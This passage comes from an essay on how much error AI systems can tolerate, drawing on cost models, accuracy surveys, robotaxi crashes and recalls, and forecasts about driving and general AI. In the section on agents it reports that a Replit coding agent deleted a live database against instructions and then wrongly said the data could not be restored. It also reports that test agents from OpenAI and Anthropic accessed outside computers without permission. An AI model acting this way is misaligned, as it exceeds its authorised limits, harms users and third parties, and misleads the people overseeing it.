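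| Accuracy | Total cost of the AI | Wages saved, one firm | Wages saved, 1,000 firms sharing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $10,000 | $450,000 | $450 million |
| 99% | $1 million | $495,000 | $495 million |
| 99.9% | $100 million | $499,500 | $499.5 million |

A single firm should stop at 90% accuracy and keep some inspectors. A thousand firms sharing the cost should go on to 99%, because spending an extra $990,000 saves them another $45 million. They should not go on to 99.9%, which would cost another $99 million and save only $4.5 million more. If inspections need 99.9% accuracy before firms can remove the inspectors, full automation is technically possible in this example but costs more than it saves.

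The example counts only wages. If each missed crack could bring down an aircraft, the third nine might be worth far more than $99 million. The example also assumes that the AI can identify which parts to pass to a person.

To apply the model, Li and colleagues chose 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations and surveyed 3,778 workers and other experts, partly about how accurate an AI would have to be at each task. They estimate that firms acting alone could profitably automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, mostly by automating part of a task. The share rises sharply if one system serves the whole economy. The model was fitted to image recognition and extends to language models only by analogy. The accuracy requirements also come from the survey, so if respondents asked for more accuracy than they would accept in practice, the 11% estimate is too low.

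The model has opposing implications for driving. The required accuracy is extremely high, which favours keeping a person at the wheel. But one driving system can serve every car a company operates, so the company can spread the cost over billions of miles. This gives it good reason to pay for extra accuracy that a single factory would never buy, and helps explain why companies have spent so much on robotaxis.

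### When checking is the expensive part

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. The first falls quickly as computing gets cheaper and AI systems learn more. The second falls slowly, because each check takes up a person's time. Comparing the two costs gives four kinds of work:

| | People can afford to check the result | Checking costs too much |
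|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | "Safe industrial" | "Runaway risk" |
| **Hard to automate** | "Human artisan" | "Pure tacit" |

Catalini and colleagues argue that this explains why AI first spread in chat, images and short pieces of code, where people can judge a result in seconds. As automation gets cheaper, more tasks move from the bottom row to the top one. Some land in the "runaway risk" box, where AI can do the task for almost nothing but checking the work is too expensive.

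The model predicts that many firms will enter that box. Suppose a person charges $200 for a task, an AI does it for $1, and a proper check of the AI's work would cost $300. Skipping the check adds a 2% chance of a $50,000 loss, or $1,000 on average. A firm that bears the whole loss should keep paying the person, but if customers or the public bear more than four-fifths of it, the firm saves money by using the AI unchecked. Costly errors therefore slow adoption only when whoever decides to adopt bears the loss. A robotaxi company usually can't avoid the loss from a crash, because everyone can see the crash and knows whose car it was. A bad budget or a subtle flaw in software is much easier to blame on something else.

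This is a theory, and Catalini and colleagues' history of early adoption has the same problem as the raw correlations. Chat and short code are quick to check, but they are also what language models learned to do first, so either fact could explain why people adopted them early.

A recent study of programmers comes closer to testing this. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), whose results MIT Sloan summarised in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. We would expect this kind of gap if people have to check code before they release it and can't check much faster than before.

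But this pattern could arise without a special bottleneck in checking. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The total time then falls by 23%, which allows 30% more releases. The other 64% includes deciding what to build, talking to users and fixing problems after installation, as well as checking. Coding activity may also overstate what programmers produce, and each release may now contain more code. Downloads didn't rise correspondingly either, and faster checking alone would not change that, because people have to want the software.

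Most software is not safety-critical, so the gap, whatever its cause, shows that a large gain in one forgiving task can produce a much smaller gain in finished work. To test whether checking is the bottleneck, researchers could compare projects that have thorough automatic tests with similar projects that don't. If it is, releases should have risen much more in the projects with those tests.

### How accurate people say AI should be

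People say they want more accuracy when the stakes are higher, although the surveys measure this crudely. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) analysed a September 2024 survey of 170 adults in four English-speaking countries. Of these, 67% said accuracy was very or extremely important in the AI tools they use at work, compared with 33% for their private lives. Only 24% chose "extremely important" for work and 9% for private life.

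We can't infer from these answers what error rate anyone would accept. Someone who calls accuracy "extremely important" may be thinking of one mistake in 50 or one in a million, and Besanson and Todeschini did not define accuracy. "Work" also covers tasks ranging from party invitations to medication. People who relied more on AI at work were less likely to demand greater accuracy there than in private life. Their standards may relax with use, or strict people may avoid relying on AI.

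An experiment with real money found that errors put people off an AI tool, but only gradually. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants saw the tool make one, three or five errors in generating diagrams, then bid for the chance to use it to earn a reward. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five, so five times as many errors reduced it by only 22%. Errors on easy diagrams did not put people off more than errors on hard ones. Participants risked nothing worse than losing the reward, so the result shows how people treat a forgiving task.

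People surveyed about cars set much stricter standards. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some judged human-driven cars and others judged self-driving ones. The self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as the human-driven ones for the same share of people to accept the risk. About half of the respondents hoped for a risk roughly 100 times lower than today's.

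Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) offered a partial explanation in *How safe is safe enough?*, based on three studies with 4,566 participants. Most people believe they drive better than average. Someone who thinks they are twice as safe as the average driver will see a car that is 50% safer than average as less safe than driving themselves. Distrust of algorithms further raises the level of safety people demand.

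### What riders and regulators accept

Waymo's record lets us compare these demands with what people do. Being four to five times as safe means having 75% to 80% fewer crashes, so Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes meets the respondents' lower standard. Its cars don't meet the hundredfold one even for serious crashes:

| Standard | How safe, compared with the average driver |
|---|---|
| Survey: as acceptable as a human-driven car | 4 to 5 times |
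| Survey: what about half of respondents hoped for | About 100 times |
| Waymo's injury crashes, through June 2026 | 5.6 times |
| Waymo's serious crashes, through June 2026 | About 20 times, from three crashes |

Waymo's first passengers in Phoenix rode in its cars long before the company could show that they were as safe as human drivers, and Tesla's driverless cars carry passengers with a much shorter record than Waymo's. Riders may care more about a short wait or a quiet car than about a safety comparison that few of them have read.

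These riders are not a fair sample of the public, because anyone who finds the cars too dangerous can take another taxi. The survey respondents were judging a risk to everyone on the road, including pedestrians, who have no such choice, so they may reasonably have asked for more safety than a passenger does.

Regulators must also decide on behalf of pedestrians, yet those who have set a legal standard require far less than a hundredfold improvement. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. If this means sober and alert drivers, whose death rate in America is roughly half the average, the cars would have to be about twice as safe as the average driver. That is only about half as strict as the survey's lower standard.

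## Accident cases: how one failure changes deployment

A standard like Britain's describes how a car should drive in general, but regulators often face the more urgent question of whether a company may keep driving after one bad accident. Their decisions and the company's actions show how much failure each will tolerate in practice.

Famous accidents are a biased sample because people are more likely to remember a crash with dramatic consequences than a similar one that changed nothing. A list of well-known cases therefore makes single failures look more decisive than they usually are. We also can't observe how fast a company would have expanded without its accident. The best substitute is to compare the company with its competitors over the same period, preferably in the same city.

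### Uber in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and a safety driver sat at the wheel to take over if it made a mistake.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 45 miles per hour. The software classified her at various times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, but it never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

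With hard braking, a car at that speed can stop in about 100 feet, which it would otherwise cover in 1.5 seconds, so the sensors had detected her in plenty of time. But the software recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for braking to prevent it. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, and the car hit her at 39 miles per hour. By rough arithmetic, full braking from the moment the software recognised the danger would have roughly halved that speed.

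Uber relied on the safety driver to handle such emergencies. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

The investigators also blamed Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, their term for a supervisor's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had cameras pointed at its safety drivers but rarely checked the recordings. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Fortune (2019) reported that less than five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people in each car to one.

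The software lacked a fairly basic skill, but companies testing unfinished software expect mistakes. Uber's more serious failure was removing most of the protections that would have kept a mistake from killing someone.

Uber stopped all testing on public roads, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. The company returned to the road in Pittsburgh nine months later, at low speeds and with two employees in each car. It told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

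In December 2020, more than two and a half years after the crash, Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, which now runs driverless trucks in Texas. The unit certainly lost nine months of testing because of the crash, and probably more, but we can't say that the crash caused the sale. In April 2019, Toyota, its supplier Denso and the investor SoftBank had agreed to put $1 billion into the unit at a valuation of $7.25 billion, so they evidently didn't think the crash had ruined it. Then the pandemic cut deeply into Uber's main business, and the company got rid of several projects that were losing money.

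After the Tempe crash, Waymo still opened its driverless service to the public in the nearby Phoenix suburbs in 2020. Arizona's rules hardly changed in the meantime. In late 2019, the NTSB complained that the state still had no process for reviewing a company's safety plans before allowing tests on public roads.

### Cruise in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi also hit her, stopped, then moved forward again and dragged her about 20 feet. According to Cruise, the software had mistaken the frontal collision for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over.

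Few drivers could have avoided hitting her, but most would have known not to move the car afterwards. The car was in a safe state once it stopped, but it moved again because the software had misinterpreted what happened.

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise had told the authorities. The firm reviewed over 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors. Its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. Cruise's representatives met several government agencies that day. They planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and the representatives didn't mention the dragging. The video Cruise showed journalists ended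 before its car hit the woman.

The firm did not find that Cruise had deliberately deceived its regulators (SiliconANGLE, *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident*, 2024), but it blamed the company's "passive, nontransparent approach" to disclosure (Fortune, 2024). Its conclusion about intent deserves some caution because Cruise and GM were its clients and it did not interview any regulators. Cruise later agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, which a headline in Associated Press' *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024) described as a penalty for lying about the crash.

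California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, and Cruise soon stopped driverless service in its other cities. GM ended the robotaxi programme in December 2024. The injury, Cruise's disclosure of the crash and the cost of the programme all contributed, and we can partly separate their effects.

An earlier accident suggests how the DMV might have responded to an injury alone. In August 2023, a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine in San Francisco, and its passenger was hurt. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the investigation. Cruise complied and kept its permits. The October injury was much worse, so it might have led to a suspension even if Cruise had described everything at once. The DMV's 22-day delay in suspending Cruise after the October crash isn't evidence of tolerance, because the department says it first learned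 of the dragging from another agency.

Poor disclosure probably made the suspension harder to lift. Regulators have to rely on a company's crash reports and safety case, so a company that leaves out the worst part of one accident gives them reason to doubt everything else it submits. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission also opened investigations, according to Smart Cities Dive. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, later said society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi as long as companies were transparent about safety. She has an obvious interest in this being true, but Cruise's experience is at least consistent with her claim.

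No regulator was forcing GM to close the Cruise robotaxi programme when it did, and Cruise had resumed supervised testing in several cities during 2024. GM (2024) attributed the decision to the "considerable time and resources" that expansion would take, and also mentioned growing competition. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* reports operating losses of more than $10 billion since 2016 on revenue of less than $500 million. GM expected to save over $1 billion a year by leaving the business, according to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development*.

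Those losses could have closed Cruise even without the accident. Ford and Volkswagen shut down their self-driving company, Argo AI, in October 2022, though it had no crash like Cruise's. But the accident made Cruise's finances worse, because the company lost more than a year of driverless service while its competitors kept operating. A company closer to making a profit might have survived the same crash.

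Waymo is the best comparison because it operated in the same city under the same regulators. Its mileage kept growing rapidly after the crash, and in June 2024 it opened its San Francisco service to anyone who wanted a ride. Neither the Tempe crash nor the San Francisco crash turned the public against the whole industry, which RAND had worried a single crash might do. Cruise's exit may have helped Waymo by removing its main competitor.

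### Waymo's recalls

A recall usually suggests that owners must bring their cars in for repair. For a robotaxi's software, it can be a formal notice of a change the company has already made. Waymo has pointed out that such recalls don't mean it takes vehicles off the road, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. These are the main problems since early 2025:

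| Problem | Reported harm | Change | Did service stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting gates and chains (recall of May 2025) | Minor crashes, no injuries | Software update before the recall | No |
| Passing stopped school buses (recall of December 2025) | No collisions | Software update before the recall | No |
| Entering flooded roads (recall of May 2026) | One empty car swept away | Immediate limits on where and when cars drive | In Georgia and Texas for a time |
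| Entering freeway construction zones (recall of June 2026) | None reported | Software update in June | On freeways only, for about ten weeks |
| Entering closed freeway lanes again (November 2026) | No collisions or injuries | Still in development in late November | On freeways only, from November 11 |

Waymo's recall over crashes into gates and chains caused little disruption. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 automated vehicles after minor crashes* (2025) reports that Waymo had updated all 1,212 affected vehicles by the time it announced the recall. In 2024, federal regulators had opened a wider investigation into Waymo's driving after 22 reports of collisions or possible traffic violations. They closed it after the company updated its software.

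School buses were a more serious test, because a car that passes a stopped one may hit a child. In every US state, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on too early. The company's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces this to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The new software could wrongly treat a car waiting behind a bus as being in the way and move it. This is the danger Littlewood and Strigini described, that a change to working software can introduce a new fault.

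Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October and installed a fix between November 5 and 17 while the cars kept carrying passengers. In December the company's safety board considered how often human drivers pass buses illegally, among other evidence, and decided to file a recall. The formula for error tolerance uses the same comparison with *h*, the human failure rate.

Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children were getting on and off buses, and says the company refused. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the district counted its 20th citation on December 1, after the correction. Waymo's filing links only 12 citations to the August release, so that release probably did not cause all of the violations. In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the correction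 had worked, because most of the known violations came after it. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, and describes an incident in Austin in which a car kept driving while a student was crossing.

When asked about the school buses, Waymo cited its fivefold reduction in injury crashes. That is a good reason not to withdraw every car, since people would then travel in more dangerous ones, but it is a poor answer to the district's narrower request. A taxi drives only a tiny share of its miles near children crossing in front of school buses, so Waymo's cars could be worse than human drivers in that situation and still be much safer on average.

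Flooded roads led to a quicker restriction. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a 40-mile-per-hour road and slowed, but still drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo limited driving at risky times and places that same day, before it had a permanent fix. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were still entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

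### Why freeways were different

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones around Phoenix six times. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo stopped driverless freeway driving. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists the changes Waymo made, including better recognition of construction zones and lower speeds near them. Freeway rides resumed at the end of July.

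On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on US 101. The next day, one tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic on another freeway. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and banned it on November 11, and that the company then suspended freeway rides in every city. Service on city streets continued, with over half a million trips a week.

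The regulator acted against Waymo, which had the best safety record in the industry, before anyone was hurt. But Waymo had earned that record on city streets, and the record seems to have protected its service only there.

Freeways also make errors harder to correct. Andrew Hawkins, transport editor of The Verge, notes in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that at 70 miles per hour, delays in communicating with remote staff become a serious problem. A car at that speed travels about 100 feet per second, so if a remote agent takes five seconds to answer, the car has moved about 500 feet by then. Stopping in the lane to wait for an answer could also be dangerous.

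A person who drives into a construction zone reveals little about other drivers, but if seven cars with the same software do it in one day, the rest of the fleet probably would too. Regulators therefore have good reason to intervene after fewer incidents than they would need for human drivers. Shared software also makes faults faster to correct, as when Waymo updated all 3,871 cars in two weeks in June.

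The DMV's response was much milder than its suspension of Cruise, but Waymo's record may not be the only reason. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) explains that rules adopted in April 2026 let the department restrict part of a company's driverless service to protect public safety. Also, nobody was hurt in the construction zones. A closer comparison with Cruise is the January 2026 accident in which a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica. NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations and Waymo's service continued, but the child's injuries were minor.

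A growing fleet will also produce more bad news even as it gets safer. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, while its own analysis of federal data shows the crash rate per mile falling. If the public reacts to the number of incidents rather than the rate, expanding to each new city makes the next incident more likely to cause a backlash.

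### When agents can reach other computers

Writing software is usually a forgiving task for an AI agent, but that depends on what else the agent can access. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the American company Replit. He had told it to make no further changes, but it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but he was able to restore it.

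Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating the databases its agent uses for development from those that customers depend on. The incident caused no lasting slowdown, and in September Replit raised $250 million and released a new agent that could work for up to 200 minutes without help. Because the backup made the mistake reversible, the main harm was lost time and embarrassment.

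The 2026 incidents had a larger effect. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents being tested had accessed outside organisations' computers without permission. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. After another incident in September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

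The pauses delayed particular training runs and one product, but did not stop either company from deploying agents. OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on September 3, and Anthropic released new models the same month. It is too early to say how long the delays will be, and we can't know what the companies would have released without the pauses.

Nobody is known to have died in these incidents, so they don't make programming safety-critical in the sense used here. But they show that a task can stop being forgiving without becoming deadly. A company can throw away a bad program, but it can't get back private data that an agent has copied to someone else's computer. The people harmed may also have had no say in whether to use the agent.

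By the formula for error tolerance, an AI that saves a net $5 per task and loses $50 per failure would break even at one extra failure in ten tasks. If an agent with the same saving can also reach a customer database, and a failure there costs $1 million, it breaks even at one in 200,000. The agent's permissions lower the failure rate it can have without losing money, even though the programming is no harder.

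This also weakens software's advantage over driving for training, because failed attempts are harmless only if the agent can't affect anything outside the training environment. If it can, training is a little like testing an unfinished car on public roads. The companies responded much as Uber did after Tempe, by pausing some training until they had better safeguards.

Developers can make much of this work forgiving again by giving the agent a copy of the database, keeping backups it can't delete, and requiring a person to approve any action that would be hard to reverse. But an agent that needs permission every few minutes saves its user much less work.

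## Forecasting record: driving against other work

Old forecasts are another way to look for the effect of high stakes. If experts expected AI to master one task long before another and the opposite happened, the tasks they misjudged may reveal what they overlooked. If they overlooked how rarely a safety-critical system can be allowed to fail, their forecasts should have been too optimistic for dangerous tasks and roughly right for forgiving ones.

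### What researchers expected in 2016

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed people who had published at the two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. In May and June 2016, 352 of the 1,634 people they contacted replied. They asked when 32 milestones would become "feasible", and when machines could be built to do certain jobs better and more cheaply than people. Neither question was about when anyone would put the machines to work.

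A random subset of at least 24 respondents judged each milestone. From each person's answers, the researchers drew a curve for the chance that the event would have happened by any given year, then averaged the curves. The forecast is the year in which the average reaches 50%. These are some of the results, with the years counted from mid-2016:

| Task | Forecast | Can one failure kill? | Physical? | Late 2026 |
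|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | No | Yes | Probably not yet |
| Write simple Python programs | 2024 | No | No | Done by about 2022 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | No | Yes | Probably not yet |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | No | No | Done by about 2023 |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | Yes | Yes | On some highways |
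| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | No | No | Almost certainly done |
| Work as a surgeon | 2053 | Yes | Yes | Not yet |
| Prove new theorems worth publishing in top journals | 2059 | No | No | Far ahead of schedule |

The surveyed researchers expected machines to drive trucks about 32 years before they could do research mathematics. According to QbitAI, Epoch AI declared the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark saturated in September 2026, after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Those problems have known answers, so a high score doesn't meet the survey's definition of research, which includes thinking of the theorem to prove. Still, people who expected machines to do research mathematics in 2059 probably wouldn't have expected that score in 2026. Driverless trucks remain few, while Anthropic says its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it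 merged in May 2026.

The date the researchers gave for trucks hasn't passed yet, so it's too early to conclude that they were too optimistic about driving. Aurora already runs some trucks without drivers in Texas. If such trucks also become cheaper than human drivers in the next year or so, the forecast will have been about right. The researchers' big error was in mathematics, where they were decades too pessimistic. Progress in driving looks slow by comparison mostly because AI improved so quickly at mathematics.

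The truck question asked about a job and the mathematics question about a milestone, but this difference can't explain why trucks came out so early, because asking about jobs seems to produce later dates. Grace and colleagues found that respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task within 45 years, while those asked about automating every occupation gave an average of 122 years, although the two questions are logically similar. For the job of AI researcher, the median forecast was between 80 and 124 years away, depending on where respondents had studied. For truck drivers, it was only 10 to 13 years away.

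### Forecasters who kept score

In *self driving car bets* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano carefully examines his own errors about driving. In early 2016, he bet that self-driving taxis would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. He gave this a 60% chance and made similar bets about a dozen times at even odds. In 2017, his median forecast for mid-2023 was 10 to 20 cities. The actual number was at most one, depending on whether Waymo's service in Phoenix counted.

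He later thought that he should have said 30% to 40%, but that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. The failure is weak evidence for 10% over 60%, favouring it by only 2.25 to 1, because the two forecasts implied a 90% and a 40% chance of failure. The dozen bets don't strengthen this evidence, because they were all on much the same event.

Christiano then made a new forecast that ten of the 50 largest American cities would have a public driverless service by January 2026, about two and a half years later. In mid-2026 he found 11 such cities on Waymo's website. He thought a few probably still had waiting lists, and guessed that his forecast would come true less than six months late. Reaching ten cities therefore took about ten years, rather than the seven or so he had first expected. That error is much smaller than the survey's error about mathematics.

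Ted Sanders made more cautious forecasts in 2018. He was certain that self-driving was solvable. He gave a 90% chance that self-driving cars would not be on sale by 2025, and a 90% chance that they would appear as taxis years before individuals could buy them. He also expected a slow, city-by-city rollout starting in the United States. In 2023 he thought these forecasts looked correct, and they still do. Tesla owners still don't have a version that can drive unsupervised, and Waymo has been adding cities for six years.

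Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published a long list of dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and has reviewed them every year since. In many of them, he predicts only that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such forecasts are easier to get right because they stay correct however late the event comes. For example, he predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027. The share in 2025 was under 8.5%, so he was right, but he admits he was far too optimistic.

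Brooks's most interesting prediction about driving is that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He acknowledges in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) that Waymo offers something that looks and feels like this in San Francisco, eight years earlier than he predicted. He doesn't count the prediction as an error, because remote staff help the cars, and he classifies such cases as "hemming and hawing".

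Whether Brooks was wrong therefore depends on how much help a driverless car may have. He wrote that cars were believed to need help every few miles, but Waymo's later filings in California work out to about once every 200 miles. At that rate the car does nearly all the driving, so it seems fairer to count the prediction as wrong. Brooks has since relaxed his standard for another prediction, that fewer than 50 of the 100 biggest cities would have driverless taxis before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in the summer of 2026, he allowed services with remote help and still declared himself right, because he couldn't see Waymo growing fivefold in 2027. Waymo was in 14 cities by September 2026, so it would need to grow about three and a half times to reach 50.

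Brooks was also surprised by progress. He predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023, which fits the rise of large language models well, but he says he had no idea what it would be.

Geoffrey Hinton made a different kind of mistake when he advised in 2016 that we stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. But reading scans is only part of their work, so a system that did it better could not replace them. Readers of the 2016 survey make a similar mistake if they take "feasible" to mean "in use".

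### What driving implies for general AI

People also use driving to forecast other kinds of AI. In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), Brooks argued that an AI with general human abilities must be able to drive, so it can't arrive before self-driving cars do. He cited Chris Urmson, the former head of Google's self-driving project, who expected driverless cars to spread onto the roads over "30 to 50 years", and concluded that human-level AI was at least that far off.

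The logic is sound if general AI includes driving, but it doesn't show which of general AI's other abilities will come first. An AI could take over most office work and still be unable to drive in snow. Urmson was also talking about how long the cars would take to spread. As a commenter on the post pointed out, Urmson expected small-scale services within five years, and Waymo's opened in 2020.

Christiano and Sanders argued about a more careful version in 2023. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) had put the chance of general AI within 20 years below 1%, partly because computers were taking so long to learn to drive. Christiano objected that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were counting the same evidence twice. They believed that AI lacked both the right algorithms and enough computing power, and either shortage alone could explain why self-driving cars drove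 badly.

As he read the paper, matching a brain would take at least 10²⁰ operations per second, and there was only a 20% chance of doing it with a thousandth of that by 2043. If driving uses a tenth of the brain, it would need 10¹⁶ operations per second even after the thousandfold saving. The computers in self-driving cars performed about 10¹⁴, or 1% of that. On those assumptions, the cars should fail whatever algorithms they used, so their failure isn't evidence about the algorithms. But if cars with such small computers learned to drive well, the paper's estimate of the computing power general AI needs would look far too high.

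Sanders called this an excellent argument but pointed out that the paper had made no such claim about driving, which Christiano conceded. When Sanders himself applied the paper's method to driving, he got a range from 10¹⁴ to 10²³. A range that wide is hard to contradict. If each tenfold step in it is equally likely, the chance that the lowest step is enough is still about 11%.

Sanders's better reply was that people generalise better than AI. If an AI and a person both practised driving from A to B until the AI was the better driver, the person would still do far better on a new route from C to D, because people understand roads in general. He thought self-driving cars in 2023 were still like this AI, good on mapped city streets but poor in unfamiliar places. He guessed that brittle driving might take 0.1% of a brain's power and robust driving 10%. On this view, a small computer that drives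 well only in prepared areas is weak evidence about general AI.

Waymo's record since then favours Christiano on computing. If its cars' computers are anywhere near his estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second, that is enough to drive in cities with far fewer injuries than people cause. The evidence on generalising is mixed, because Waymo has moved into new cities quickly but prepares each one first.

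Christiano proposed a test of this, which was whether a car could match a tourist driving in a randomly chosen American city, with a similar trade-off between speed and accidents. He gave about an 80% chance that one would within ten years, and offered to bet on it. Sanders was more than 99% sure that the tourist was better in 2023, and 75% sure the tourist would still be better in 2030. Sanders also listed what would change his mind about general AI:

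| What happens by 2030 | Effect on his forecast for general AI | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis still struggle with crowded parking lots and rare situations | Less likely | They still struggle with some rare situations |
| Robotaxis are common across the US but rare elsewhere, and so are private self-driving cars | No change | Heading this way |
| Cars beat people on many measures, such as speed and choice of route, as well as crashes | More likely | Crashes only |
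| Cars quickly learn new places and rules, and spread across all countries | Much more likely | Fast growth in American cities, but nothing like this worldwide |

He added that if most cars and trucks still needed drivers in 2043, general AI at human cost had probably not arrived either.

There is plenty of evidence for the first row besides the flooded roads and construction zones. In December 2025, a power cut turned off the traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but they often requested confirmation from a remote agent that it was safe, and the agents couldn't keep up. Stationary cars blocked streets until Waymo paused the service. Brooks also describes standing in front of a Waymo car to stop it from squeezing past a delivery truck with a long load sticking out. The car tried three times before turning round.

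Brooks's complaints are also relevant to the third row. He took two dozen Waymo rides in 2025 and usually waited longer than he would have for an Uber, and the car rarely dropped him at his door. A passenger can easily forgive these failures, but prompt pickup and accurate drop-off are part of a taxi driver's job.

The forecast in the last row is the closest to being proved wrong. Waymo nearly tripled its number of cities in the first nine months of 2026. Sanders has said he would have to change his mind a lot if it does the same abroad before 2030.

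### Which explanation fits the errors

The survey's forgiving tasks are the best evidence on what the researchers overlooked. AI managed essays and simple programs earlier than they forecast, and mathematics much earlier. Laundry and LEGO appear to be late. In January 2026, Brooks described the grasping in humanoid robots' demonstration videos as painfully slow. He predicted in 2018 that no robot would carry parcels from a van to inside a front door before 2028, and he now expects it to take much longer than that. Low error tolerance can't explain these delays, because a badly folded shirt, a misplaced LEGO brick or a dropped parcel does very little harm.

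*Moravec's paradox* fits them much better. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec and others noticed that it is easier to make computers match adults at board games or intelligence tests than to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Moravec attributed this to evolution, which has been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. Seeing feels easy to us because we are so good at it. Christiano applied this to driving, which he thought could be at least as hard as being an engineer or scientist. Although the idea was well known long before 2016, the researchers still expected AI to do laundry first.

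Driving may also involve a kind of perception that is hard to specify. The blog post *what happened to self driving cars* (2021) partly attributes the cars' delay to the silent communication between drivers, or between a driver and a pedestrian. Its writer had expected the cars to be commonplace by 2020.

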